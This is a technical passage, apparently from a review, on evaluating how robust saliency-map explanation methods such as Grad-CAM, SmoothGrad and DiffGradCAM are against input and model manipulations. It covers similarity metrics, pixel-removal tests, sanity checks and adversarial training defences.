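The training method, R2ET, rewards large gaps and penalises large second derivatives. It raised the share of surviving top pixels under ERAttack from 59.0 to 85.7 per cent on MNIST and from 66.5 to 75.0 per cent on CIFAR-10. R2ET makes a network's maps more stable without changing the explanation method.

### Disagreement on the same maps

Which method ranks as most robust can depend on the score used. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues tested ten explanation methods on skin photographs, retinal scans and chest X-rays, using eight networks. Their attack lowers the saliency of the top pixels, with a perturbation budget of 2 out of 255. They measured the change in the maps by Euclidean distance, SSIM and a new score for "agreement".

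To compute agreement, they average each pixel with its neighbours in a 3 × 3 window, scale both maps to sum to one, and subtract the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them from 1. The divergence is the same quantity as $V$ in the section on realistic maps, here for two maps and scaled to run from 0 to 1. These are the results for four methods on skin photographs with the network ResNet50:

| Method | Agreement (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | Euclidean distance (lower is better) |
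|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Input gradient | 0.75 | 0.29 | 17.3 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.62 | 0.47 | 11.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.62 | 0.53 | 50.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.78 | 0.62 | 9.5 |

SmoothGrad ranks first on all three measures (agreement, SSIM and distance). The input gradient is a close second by agreement but last by SSIM. Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, is second by SSIM and last by distance.

Repetto and colleagues say the scores disagree because SSIM and distance compare individual pixels, while agreement compares regions. They recommend agreement for images. But part of the disagreement probably comes from the scores' different ceilings and chance levels. Grad-CAM++ highlights broad regions, so its maps can change much more in Euclidean distance than gradient maps, whose bright points are scattered. Averaging also raises the agreement between noisy maps by making them more even. If half the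 pixels in each averaged map score three times as much as the other half, and the two patterns are unrelated, the agreement is still 0.91.

The measures also ranked the methods differently under ordinary image noise. After JPEG compression of the skin photographs, Grad-CAM++ did better than SmoothGrad on ResNet50 by agreement (0.83 against 0.77) and SSIM (0.78 against 0.61), but worse by distance (25.9 against 9.6). The network's accuracy also fell from 91 to 77 per cent, so some of the maps changed because the prediction did.

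### Whether any score tracks what people notice

A score would be easier to defend if it matched how similar two maps look to viewers. The closest evidence concerns maps of where people look in an image, which resemble saliency maps but do not explain a classifier. Xia and colleagues showed 16 people a true map and two predicted ones, and asked which prediction looked more like the true map. They compared the 134,400 answers with ten common scores, including histogram intersection, correlation and the earth mover's distance, and found a large gap between the scores and the viewers' judgments. A neural network trained on the answers matched the viewers better than any of the ten scores.

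The display can also influence such judgements. In earlier tests, the same group used a common rainbow colour scale, but later replaced it because distances between its colours may not match the differences people perceive. A benchmark that cites human judgement therefore has to specify the colour scale.

Kamath and colleagues showed people a flower photograph with two explanation maps, one for the original image and one for an altered version, and asked about the maps without saying which was which. For two images altered by the top-k attack, 70 and 81 per cent of participants gave answers that the paper counts as agreeing with LENS rather than top-k intersection. For one image altered by random noise, 94 per cent did.

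These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The category includes people who said both maps explain the image well "but are dissimilar", and people who preferred the altered map. Both groups saw a difference, which agrees with the top-k intersection scores. The percentages also match 19 of 27, 22 of 27 and 29 of 31 answers, so the survey was probably small.

In another user study, *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) gave 166 participants maps from Grad-CAM, LIME or guided backpropagation, a gradient method that passes only positive values backwards. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants saw three images with their maps and estimated how often the classifier was right on that class. Those with Grad-CAM maps were off by 18 percentage points on average, compared with 20 for guided backpropagation and 21 for LIME.

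Kares and colleagues then checked whether mathematical scores predicted these errors. Their robustness score, average sensitivity, is the average change in a map under small random changes to the image. People who saw Grad-CAM or LIME maps estimated accuracy better for the classes whose maps were more sensitive, although the researchers had expected stable maps to help. There was no clear relationship for guided backpropagation.

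The study undermines the assumption that a method with a better robustness score will also be more useful to people, but it is too weak to show that unstable maps are better. It used only 12 classes, which differ in many ways besides the sensitivity of their maps. The analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between classes, so its significance tests probably overstate the strength of the evidence. The changes were also random, not adversarial.

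None of these studies establishes how large a change has to be before a viewer notices it. A benchmark designer could test this by showing people pairs of maps, some identical and some from before and after a manipulation, and asking whether they differ. The results would provide a score threshold for noticeable change with the chosen display and explanation method.

### Which scores to report together

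No single score covers position, shape and brightness, so a benchmark needs several scores that miss different kinds of change. The following set is a suggestion. Each score should compare maps on the coarse grid that the method uses to compute them. For pixel-level maps, the designer first needs to average over blocks, fixing the block size before seeing any results.

- **Top-k intersection, corrected for chance.** This shows whether the brightest region is still the same. Two values of $k$ are better than one, and the raw overlap, the chance level and the lowest possible value belong in the same table.
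- **Earth mover's distance, in cells.** Low overlap with a small distance means that the map has drifted locally, while low overlap with a large distance means that it now highlights another part of the image.
- **Histogram intersection.** It uses every score in the map and has the same range for compact and broad maps. Methods with negative scores need cosine similarity instead, since histogram intersection assumes that all scores are positive or zero.
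- **The same three scores between the manipulated map and the target**, if the attack has one. They belong next to the fooling success rate.
- **The same scores for harmless changes.** For input manipulations this means random noise with the same budget, and for model manipulations the control model.

Mean squared error and SSIM are worth adding only for comparison with older papers. A benchmark should report the 5th and 95th percentiles of every score alongside the average. Even a complete shift in the highlighted region doesn't prove that the map is misleading, because a retrained model may now actually rely on something else.

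## Telling a misleading map from a changed model

A map that changes after a manipulation may be misleading or justified. A map that stays the same is just as ambiguous, because the explanation method may be robust or may simply ignore the model. Assuming that the map was accurate before the manipulation, there are four cases:

| | The model uses the same evidence as before | The model uses different evidence |
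|---|---|---|
| **The map changes** | The map is misleading | The change is justified |
| **The map stays the same** | The method is robust | The method has missed a real change |

A score for how far the map has moved cannot distinguish a misleading map from a changed model. It penalises a method whose maps correctly follow a change in the model and rewards one whose maps ignore it. Even when the map should move, it can move to the wrong place, for example to the sky when the model has switched from relying on the dog to relying on the grass. The benchmark designer therefore needs evidence about the model that doesn't come from the explanation method under test.

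### The same answer from different evidence

In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue that most attacks on explanations ignore the possibility that the model's reasoning has changed. These attacks require only that the predicted class stays the same, which is a weak constraint. With two classes, a model that chose its answers at random would repeat its answer half the time.

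To show that the evidence can change, Ju and colleagues built a text classifier in two parts. The first part selects a fifth of the words in a film review, and the second classifies the review from those words alone. They then replaced some words with similar ones, searching for versions that kept the prediction but changed the selection as much as possible. They counted synonyms as the same word when comparing selections. With 10 per cent of the words replaced, 31.8 per cent of the reviews had a version whose selection did not overlap with the original. With 20 per cent replaced, 50.5 per cent did.

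This design probably exaggerates the effect, because a tiny change can push a word out of the selection, whereas an ordinary network uses all the words. Still, the experiment shows that manipulating an input can change the evidence a model uses without changing its answer. Ju and colleagues suggest testing explanation methods on networks trained to withstand adversarial inputs and excluding low-confidence predictions. Both steps make a change of evidence less likely without ruling it out.

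### Removing pixels

A more direct check removes the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how far the predicted probability falls. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) averages this fall over $K$ steps and over all images:

$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}_x\big[p(x)-p(x^{(k)})\big]$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the predicted class and $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals. A high value means the map ranks influential pixels first.

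Suppose a photograph consists of a dog's head, its body and two patches of background. Removing the head lowers the probability of "dog" by 0.5, removing the body lowers it by another 0.2, and removing the background has no effect. If the original map ranks the head first and the body second, the total fall in probability after each removal is 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7, and the AOPC is 0.65. If the manipulated model's map ranks the regions in reverse order, the falls are 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.7, and the AOPC is about 0.23. The table also shows what would happen if the manipulated model actually relied on the background.

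| Order of removal | Original model | Manipulated model, same evidence | Manipulated model, now relies on background |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Original map | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Random (average) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| New map | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.65 |

Heo and colleagues ran this check on 10,000 ImageNet images, using a DenseNet121 whose Grad-CAM maps they had altered by top-k fooling. Removing pixels in the original map's order gave almost identical curves for the original and manipulated models. Removing pixels in the new map's order gave both models lower curves than random removal did. They conclude that the manipulated model still relied on similar parts of the image and that its new map was wrong.

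The match between the two models' curves is stronger evidence than the new map's poor result, which partly follows from the attack because top-k fooling pushes the original top cells down the order of removal. However, the curves are averages, and removing the main object would disrupt almost any classifier, so two models could have the same average curve and still differ on many images. A designer should compare the models image by image and include the control model.

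Heo and colleagues report the check for only one network and one attack. For active fooling, a simpler version would be to cover first the elephant in a composite picture, then the fire engine instead, and see which lowers the probability of "elephant" more.

The choice of what replaces the removed pixels can decide the result. Ju and colleagues compared three explanation methods for text. Leave-one-out had the highest AOPC when they deleted the top-ranked words (0.541), Marg did best when they replaced those words with plausible alternatives (0.391), and HEDGE did best when they blanked out the unimportant words instead (0.978). Each method did best under the kind of removal that most resembled its own procedure. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, reports that the result also depends on the size of the removed pieces and on whether the test tracks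 the predicted or the true class.

Ju and colleagues conclude that nobody should use such tests to rank explanation methods. The check described here is narrower because it compares two maps from the same method on the same model. A designer should still repeat it with several fills for the removed pixels, such as blur, average colour and plausible texture, and treat the result as unresolved if the fill changes which map does better. Another known remedy, retraining the model on images with the pixels removed, would not work here because the retrained model would no longer be the manipulated one.

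Images with missing pixels are also unlike real data, and Anders and colleagues' construction changes the model on just such images. In the earlier example with the added $10x_2$, filling the second pixel with 0.5 instead of its usual 0 raises the dog logit by 5, so a removal test would suggest that the pixel matters. The manipulated map is accurate for these images but misleading for real ones. Filling the pixel with a value that keeps images close to real data, here 0, avoids the error.

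A dishonest developer could also prepare for the test. Ju and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and others in which one network detects altered inputs and a different model processes them. Benchmark designers can rule out this trick because they build the manipulation themselves, but auditors cannot.

The softmax shift needs no removal test, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged even for images with missing pixels.

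### The dispute over insertion and deletion

Deletion and insertion are two common tests closely related to AOPC. Deletion removes the highest-ranked regions first and measures the area under the probability curve, where a smaller area is better. Insertion starts from a baseline such as a blurred image and restores the highest-ranked regions first, so a larger area is better.

*DiffGradCAM* rejects insertion and deletion for its SHAM benchmark. It argues that they measure the response to artificial changes in the pixels, whereas passive fooling preserves predictions on natural images and alters only the explanations. It instead uses the mean squared difference between the original network's maps and those of the network fine-tuned on SHAMs.

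The argument is correct about susceptibility. A method whose maps did not change could have an equally poor deletion score before and after the attack. But the squared difference cannot show whether a changed map is misleading or justified, which is a serious gap for SHAMs in particular. If the *CYBORG* penalty can make a network rely on the regions people marked, the same penalty with a SHAM may make it rely on the edges of the image. A map highlighting the edges would then be accurate, but the benchmark would count it as fooled.

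Deletion can help to show whether the map is misleading or the model has changed. The designer blurs the outer ring of each test image and, separately, the centre, then compares how much each blur lowers the manipulated network's probabilities. If only blurring the centre lowers them, a map that highlights the ring is misleading. The two areas should be equal in size, since blurring more of an image usually lowers the probabilities more.

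With Grad-CAM and related methods, a cell at the edge of a late feature map may contain information about the centre of the image, because each cell depends on a much larger part of the image than the square it covers. The designer can test this by setting the feature maps to zero in the ring instead of blurring the image there. If zeroing lowers the probabilities but blurring does not, the map is right about the cells and wrong about the pixels underneath them.

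### A network with a known blind spot

Pixel removal always leaves some doubt about the model. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau avoid this doubt in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* by building a network that cannot use part of the image. They trained a network similar to VGG16 on ImageNet, but kept all the weights connecting the lower 9 of the 14 rows in its last feature maps to the next layer at zero. The other five rows cover the top 80 of the image's 224 pixel rows, but their values depend on the top 170, so the bottom 54 rows, or 24 per cent of the image, cannot affect the output. The network's top-5 accuracy was 87.0 per cent, compared with 90.4 per cent without this restriction.

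Each test image contained two objects of the same class, one in the unused strip. Taimeskhanov and colleagues divided the Euclidean norm of the map inside the strip by that of the whole map. A correct map scores 0, and a uniform map scores 49 per cent, the square root of the strip's 24 per cent share of the area. The table gives the average scores in per cent.

| Method | Pairs of photographs | Generated images |
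|---|:---:|:---:|
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| ScoreCAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Nobody attacked these maps, so the errors come from the methods themselves. Grad-CAM errs because it multiplies every activation in a channel by the channel's average gradient. Suppose a channel has one usable cell with an activation of 3 and a gradient of 2, and one blocked cell with an activation of 5 and a gradient of 0. The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM scores the usable cell 3 and the blocked cell 5, and the blocked cell appears brighter. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, which gives scores of 6 and 0.

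Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that, in a simple untrained network with more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM score is positive wherever the image isn't blank, even in the half of the image that the network cannot use.

These results cast doubt on some of the robustness scores in *DiffGradCAM*. On ResNet-50, fine-tuning with SHAMs changed HiResCAM's maps by 0.217 and EigenCAM's by 0.068, so EigenCAM looks far more robust. The order was the same on DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3, but reversed on ConvNeXt-Tiny. EigenCAM does not take the class into account, and its maps may be stable partly because they ignore how the network uses its features. This is only a possible explanation, because the two papers used different networks.

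A designer could combine the blocked network with a manipulation by keeping the blocked weights at zero while fine-tuning pulls the maps towards the unused strip. Any map that moves there is then false by construction. A softmax shift that added the strip's activations to every logit would also work against HiResCAM.

### Controlling the whole rule

A blocked strip only rules out one location for the evidence. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) instead control the rule that a network learns. Their benchmark, SMERF, uses black images of 64 × 64 pixels with objects in random positions. Each image contains an A, a B or no letter, and may also contain a large box, a small box or both, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations.

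The benchmark uses seven labeling rules and trains a separate network on images labeled by each one. One rule, for example, assigns class 1 only if both boxes are present. In tests on new images with every combination of objects, each network is almost always right, which would be very unlikely if it had learned a different rule. For the network trained on the two-box rule, a correct map of an image with both boxes and a letter highlights the boxes but not the letter. A method succeeds if more than half of the map's total score falls on the relevant objects.

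When a rule involved only one object, most methods succeeded on average, but plain gradients, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation did not. Only one version of DeepLIFT succeeded on every combination that Kim and colleagues checked for both single-object rules. When a rule involved several objects, only one version of LRP succeeded on all combinations, and only for one rule. Maps also got worse as more objects appeared, even irrelevant ones. With photographs of baseball stadiums as backgrounds, every method fell far short of the threshold on its worst combination, even for single-object rules.

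A benchmark designer could use SMERF to test whether maps follow a real change in the evidence a model uses, although it was not designed for manipulated models. Suppose one network has learned "class 1 if the large box is present" and another "class 1 if both boxes are present". They give the same answer on nine of the twelve combinations. On an image with both boxes, the map should highlight only the large box for the first network and both boxes for the second. A method that produces the same map for both networks fails to show this difference, but would still do well on a plain stability score.

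### Maps that ignore the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* introduced the standard test for saliency methods that are insensitive to the model. The test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, either in a single layer or layer by layer from output to input, and compares the maps before and after. A second version trains a new network on randomly shuffled labels. Maps that barely change in either test cannot depend much on what the network has learned.

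Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, and their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the scores. The bird in one test photograph remained recognisable in the map after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. The rank correlation of signed values fell to about zero almost immediately.

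Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the test's outcome depends on the images. If a picture contains a single digit on a black background, the maps for a trained network and a random one may both correctly highlight the digit, so their similarity is not evidence for or against the method. Yona and Greenfeld trained a network on pairs of small ImageNet photographs in which only one photograph determined the label. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted only the relevant photograph for the trained network, but both photographs for the random one. They conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. Although their evidence consists of example maps without scores, the practical lesson that the test needs images with several objects is sound.

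In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) examined the same problem without random weights. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three sets of photographs. In the first set, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats. In the second it appeared on half of each, and the third had no watermarks. The networks trained on the first set clearly used the watermark, since their AUROC dropped from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer indicated the class. AUROC measures how well a model separates two classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

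The maps hardly reflected this. For all three groups of networks, the watermark area received about twice the average importance if the test image had a watermark, and about average importance if it did not. The watermark's presence in the test image explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in that area's importance. Whether the watermark had been informative or merely common in training explained only 2 to 3 per cent. The maps assigned the watermark the most importance for networks trained without watermarks.

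These findings cast doubt on the story of the watermarked horse photographs in the Pascal VOC collection, because LRP might have highlighted the watermark even if it had not been linked to the class. Clark and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, deconvolution and two versions of LRP, but not plain gradients or Grad-CAM. They also used absolute values throughout, which may have hidden differences in sign like those reported in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

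Grad-CAM passes the weight randomisation test, yet Heo and colleagues fooled it on most images. These results are compatible because randomising the weights destroys the model's predictions, whereas a manipulation keeps the model working. To pass the test, a method has to respond to the weights, and an attacker exploits that response. Sarpong and Commey describe such checks as necessary but not sufficient.

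A method that ignored the weights completely would be immune to model manipulation. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a rank correlation of about 1.00 for SplitLRP, a variant of LRP, when the last three layers of a VGG16 are randomised. A benchmark that manipulated only those layers could rate SplitLRP as almost perfectly robust. Including an edge detector among the methods tested would expose this problem, because an edge detector doesn't use the weights and would get a perfect score against every model manipulation.

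### A fragile method or a fragile network

With input manipulations, the fault may lie in the network. A poorly trained network may respond very differently to two images that look the same, in which case their maps should differ too. In December 2025, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, proposed a definition of similar images that takes the network's output into account. An image $\tilde x$ is similar to $x$ if

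$$|z_y(x)-z_y(\tilde x)|\le\delta\quad\text{and}\quad\|x-\tilde x\|_2\le\rho,$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the class predicted for $x$. Their measure, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average Euclidean distance between the map of $x$ and the maps of similar images. Lower values are better.

Kiourti and colleagues find similar images by training a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. The real images are about 1,500 copies of $x$, so the generator learns to produce close variants of it. Two extra loss terms control the logit and preserve the predicted class. Each image needs its own generator, which takes about 46 seconds to train for CIFAR-10 and three minutes for a chest X-ray. They prefer this method to adding random noise because noise often changes the predicted class. In one example,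 about 50 per cent of images were misclassified with noise of up to 0.05 per pixel, and 85 per cent with noise of up to 0.06.

OSR ranked the explanation methods in the same order for well-trained networks as for networks trained for only one or two passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, these networks were 83.9 and 56.9 per cent accurate, respectively. An older measure, sensitivity, takes the largest difference between the map of $x$ and the maps of nearby training images with the same predicted class. It ranked Integrated Gradients last on the well-trained CIFAR-10 network but fourth on the poorly trained one.

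A stable ranking is desirable, but it doesn't prove that OSR measures only the method. The formula does not put the maps on a common scale, so a method with small scores could rank as robust on every network. The definition of similarity is also loose. The published examples use $\delta=5$, and if the other logits stay the same, a drop of 5 lowers a probability of 0.999 to 0.87. Even two images with identical logits may give the network different evidence, as in Ju and colleagues' film reviews. And because OSR averages over generated images, it is weak evidence about the worst case that an attacker would look for.

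The published loss for the generator also contradicts the text, which requires logits at most $\delta$ apart. The formula instead penalises images until the logit has dropped by at least $\delta$. Anyone who reimplements the method should check the logits of the generated images directly.

Kiourti and colleagues also measured faithfulness by replacing random sets of pixels with a baseline and correlating each set's total score in the map with the resulting drop in the output. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method by OSR but the least faithful, while Integrated Gradients was less robust and more faithful. They ask whether robustness trades off against faithfulness. The faithfulness score depends on the choice of baseline, as in any pixel-removal test, but the result is a good reason to publish a faithfulness score for the unmanipulated model next to every robustness score.

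## Comparing explanation methods under the same attack

A fair comparison of explanation methods computes every method's maps for the same model and images, before and after the model is manipulated. *DiffGradCAM* does this on ImageNet for twelve CAM methods, six of them new. It fine-tunes four pretrained networks for one epoch each with the SHAM, the false target that highlights the edge of the grid. It then measures how much each method's maps change on 5,000 validation images, five per class.

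### Explaining a difference between logits

Grad-CAM starts from the logit $z_c$ of one class. DiffGradCAM keeps the rest of the formula but starts from the logit minus an aggregate $\beta_c$ of the other classes' logits:

$$\Delta_c=z_c-\beta_c$$

With $C$ classes, the three versions of the aggregate are

$$\text{mean: }\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j\neq c}z_j,\qquad \text{max: }\max_{j\neq c}z_j,\qquad \text{LSE: }\log\Big(\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j\neq c}e^{z_j}\Big).$$

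If the class has a logit of 5 and its two rivals have logits of 2 and 0, the rivals' mean is 1, their maximum is 2 and their LSE (log-sum-exp) aggregate is 1.43. The LSE aggregate always lies between the other two.

Suppose an attacker adds the same function $g(x)$ to every logit, as in the softmax shift. The mean version becomes

$$(z_c+g)-\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j\neq c}(z_j+g)=z_c-\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j\neq c}z_j,$$

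because the sum contains $C-1$ copies of $g$. The function also cancels in the other two versions. In the earlier two-pixel example, the difference between the dog and cat logits is $2x_1$ with or without the added $10x_2$.

The gaps between logits stay the same only if the same amount is added to every logit. Raising the dog logit alone widens its gap to the others, which contradicts *DiffGradCAM*'s argument that its method is robust because "inflating a single logit does not alter those gaps". In the 3 × 3 example with swapped channel weights, DiffGradCAM's map would move from the centre to the corner, exactly as Grad-CAM's does.

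On unmanipulated networks, the mean version reproduces Grad-CAM almost perfectly, with a mean squared error below 0.001 on all four. This is probably because, before the final ReLU and apart from a constant factor, it equals the Grad-CAM map minus the average map over all classes, and that average is small after ordinary training. Each training step changes the final-layer weights of the different classes by amounts that sum to zero, and weight decay shrinks whatever the classes had in common at the start. The max and LSE versions differ more from Grad-CAM (0.085 and 0.062 on DenseNet-121) because they explain something narrower, such as why the image shows a labrador rather than its closest rival.

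This would also explain why the mean version resists the SHAM. The penalty sets the same target for every class, so the network can lower the penalty without losing accuracy by adding one pattern to every class's map, and the mean version subtracts that pattern.

### The scores on four networks

The table gives the mean squared error between the maps before and after fine-tuning, with every map scaled to run from 0 to 1. Lower scores mean more stable maps, and bold marks the lowest score for each network.

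| Method | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Grad-CAM | 0.1019 | 0.2318 | 0.2549 | 0.1109 |
| EigenCAM | 0.0724 | 0.0675 | 0.0506 | 0.1734 |
| HiResCAM | 0.1339 | 0.2165 | 0.2295 | 0.0829 |
| XGradCAM | 0.1157 | 0.2165 | 0.2295 | 0.0829 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.1661 | 0.1556 | 0.0657 | 0.1098 |
| MeanDiffGradCAM | 0.0460 | 0.0567 | 0.0402 | 0.1153 |
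| MaxDiffGradCAM | 0.1200 | 0.0914 | 0.1237 | 0.0860 |
| LSEDiffGradCAM | 0.1050 | 0.0804 | 0.1133 | **0.0810** |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.0299 | 0.0629 | **0.0351** | 0.1477 |
| MeanDiffGradCAM++ | **0.0277** | **0.0519** | 0.0361 | 0.1442 |
| MaxDiffGradCAM++ | 0.0335 | 0.0686 | 0.0456 | 0.0908 |
| LSEDiffGradCAM++ | 0.0309 | 0.0636 | 0.0436 | 0.0906 |

On ResNet-50, replacing Grad-CAM with the mean version cuts the score by about three quarters, from 0.2318 to 0.0567. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, the scores are 0.1109 and 0.1153, so the mean version has no advantage.

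The "++" versions apply the same idea to Grad-CAM++, which uses only positive gradients in its channel weights. Both they and plain Grad-CAM++ score well on the first three networks, with plain Grad-CAM++ scoring 0.0299 on DenseNet-121. Subtracting the mean of the other logits changes the score by at most 0.011 on any network, and makes it slightly worse on Inception-v3. Most of the improvement over Grad-CAM therefore comes from Grad-CAM++ rather than from logit differences.

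The paper's text names LSEDiffGradCAM++ and MaxDiffGradCAM++ as the best methods on ConvNeXt-Tiny, but in its table LSEDiffGradCAM, HiResCAM, XGradCAM and MaxDiffGradCAM all have lower scores. The paper recommends the mean versions as "the safest default", but they do worse than Grad-CAM on this network.

The Grad-CAM and HiResCAM rows provide a check on the software. In ResNet-50, every cell in a channel of the last feature maps has the same gradient, so the two methods should give identical maps and scores, but the table lists 0.2318 for Grad-CAM and 0.2165 for HiResCAM. Something else must differ between the two calculations, such as the layer or the order of scaling and enlarging. Gaps of about 0.015 elsewhere in the table could have the same cause, including every difference between Grad-CAM++ and its mean version.

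If a map starts as a bell-shaped spot in the centre of a 7 × 7 grid and turns completely into the SHAM, the squared error is about 0.63. Grad-CAM's averages of 0.10 to 0.25 suggest that the attack usually succeeded only in part, or succeeded fully on a minority of images. The scores measure distance from the original map, not from the SHAM, so it is unclear from them how many maps ended up at the edge. The scores for the twelve methods are also not all on the same scale, because the maximum squared error depends on how broad the maps are.

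### What the comparison leaves out

*DiffGradCAM* fine-tunes each network once and reports that most differences between methods are statistically significant, but its test only accounts for variation between images. With 5,000 images and a standard deviation of around 0.07, each average has a standard error of about 0.001, so even tiny differences count as significant. Fine-tuning again with another random seed could shift the averages by more than that. The paper's iris experiment did use five seeds.

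There is no control model either, so a method that looks vulnerable might simply be one whose maps drift easily in ordinary training.

The main text gives no ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning, and the good result on the seven-class iris task may not hold for 1,000 classes. If ConvNeXt-Tiny lost more accuracy than ResNet-50, its maps would be expected to change more as well, so comparing the two columns would be unfair.

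These gaps matter less for comparisons within a column, since all twelve methods explained the same manipulated network. Those comparisons depend mainly on which method the attack was designed to fool.

### Transfer tests and adaptive attacks

The SHAM penalty acts on the ordinary map of a single class, so for Grad-CAM the experiment is an adaptive attack, one optimised against the method being tested. For DiffGradCAM it is a transfer test, which measures how an attack optimised against one method affects another. The table therefore compares Grad-CAM's result under an adaptive attack with DiffGradCAM's result under a transferred one.

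The ranking of explanation methods can reverse depending on which method the attack targets. In Heo and colleagues' border attacks on VGG19, whichever of LRP and Grad-CAM was not the target looked far more robust. When each method was attacked directly, the two were about equally weak.

A reversal is quite possible for DiffGradCAM. If the SHAM penalty works mainly through a pattern shared by all classes, the mean version removes the pattern this attack can most easily exploit. An adaptive attacker would replace $z_c$ with $\Delta_c$ in the penalty. A shared pattern would then no longer lower the penalty, and training would need changes that survive the subtraction, such as shifting weight between channels. This may be harder and may reduce accuracy. If so, DiffGradCAM would be a real improvement, but the existing experiment cannot show whether this is the case.

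Attacking the mean version on all four networks would be feasible, taking about 20 hours on one graphics card. Fine-tuning took five hours per network, and the mean version takes as long to compute as Grad-CAM, about 50 milliseconds per map.

Transfer tests are still useful because real attackers may not know which method the viewer will use, or may prefer a method that takes less computation to attack. Wang and colleagues point out that the plain gradient takes much less than SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. They altered 200 ImageNet photographs to change only the plain gradient maps of a ResNet50, then computed other maps of the same photographs. The Integrated Gradients maps changed more than those from SmoothGrad or Uniform Gradient, which averages the gradient over points drawn evenly from a region around the image. The two smoothing methods also did better on most measures when attacked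 directly, so the two kinds of test broadly agree in this case.

Adaptive attacks can also show that a method's benefit depends on the network. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* directly attacks smoothed gradient maps on CIFAR-10. On an ordinary network, the top-k intersection after the attack was 0.39 with smoothing and 0.34 without. On a network trained to keep its Integrated Gradients maps stable, smoothing lowered the intersection from 0.66 to 0.63.

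Results from adaptive attacks and transfer tests are clearest in a grid with one row for each attacked method and one column for each measured method. The adaptive attacks are on the diagonal, and the transfer tests fill the other cells. A method's robustness is the worst result in its column, since an attacker can choose any row. In Heo and colleagues' results, some attacks did more damage to other methods than to the one they targeted, so the worst result is not always on the diagonal.

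With twelve methods and four networks, the grid needs 48 fine-tuning runs, which would take about 240 hours at the SHAM study's speed. ScoreCAM would take longer because each map takes 1,160 milliseconds. Each attack should get the same number of attempts to find good settings and the same limit on lost accuracy, because otherwise the differences along the diagonal would reflect how well the experimenter tuned each attack.

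### Adversarial training as a defence

A developer can change the network instead of the explanation method. *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training* (Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 to resist input manipulations, with Grad-CAM as the only explanation method.

Plain adversarial training uses images altered to cause wrong predictions and does not take saliency maps into account. The study tests three versions of it (PGD-AT, TRADES and MART), along with an extension of each, marked "X-", that also attacks the maps and penalises changes in them. It also tests three defences that other researchers designed for explanations. RAR penalises differences between the maps of original and attacked images, CRC compares the maps of original and randomly altered images, and ATEX trains on changes perpendicular to the gradient.

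The attack in the table below may change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255. It is designed to turn the Grad-CAM map into a square while preserving the prediction. The threshold for success is a squared error of 0.084, which Hahnemann and colleagues chose because it best separated the sample maps that most of seven annotators judged close to the square from the rest. This is more defensible than a limit that the experimenters set by eye. The last two columns show, in mean squared error, how far the attack moved the defended network's maps and how far the defence itself moved the maps of clean images.

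| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Fooling rate (%) | Moved by attack | Moved by defence |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| None | 91.9 | 99.8 | 0.163 | 0 |
| PGD-AT | 76.1 | 0.3 | 0.014 | 0.044 |
| TRADES | 79.8 | 0.3 | 0.013 | 0.036 |
| MART | 74.6 | 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.047 |
| X-PGD-AT | 71.0 | 99.9 | 0.065 | 0.099 |
| X-TRADES | 88.1 | 0.2 | 0.011 | 0.045 |
| X-MART | 83.5 | 69.2 | 0.041 | 0.095 |
| RAR | 87.1 | 98.3 | 0.079 | 0.093 |
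| ATEX | 87.8 | 30.8 | 0.067 | 0.050 |
| CRC | 77.2 | 38.4 | 0.059 | 0.108 |

Plain adversarial training almost eliminated the attack and beat the existing dedicated defences by a wide margin. According to the abstract, all the defences lowered clean accuracy, by 5 to 22 percentage points. The three plain versions lowered it by 12 to 17 points.

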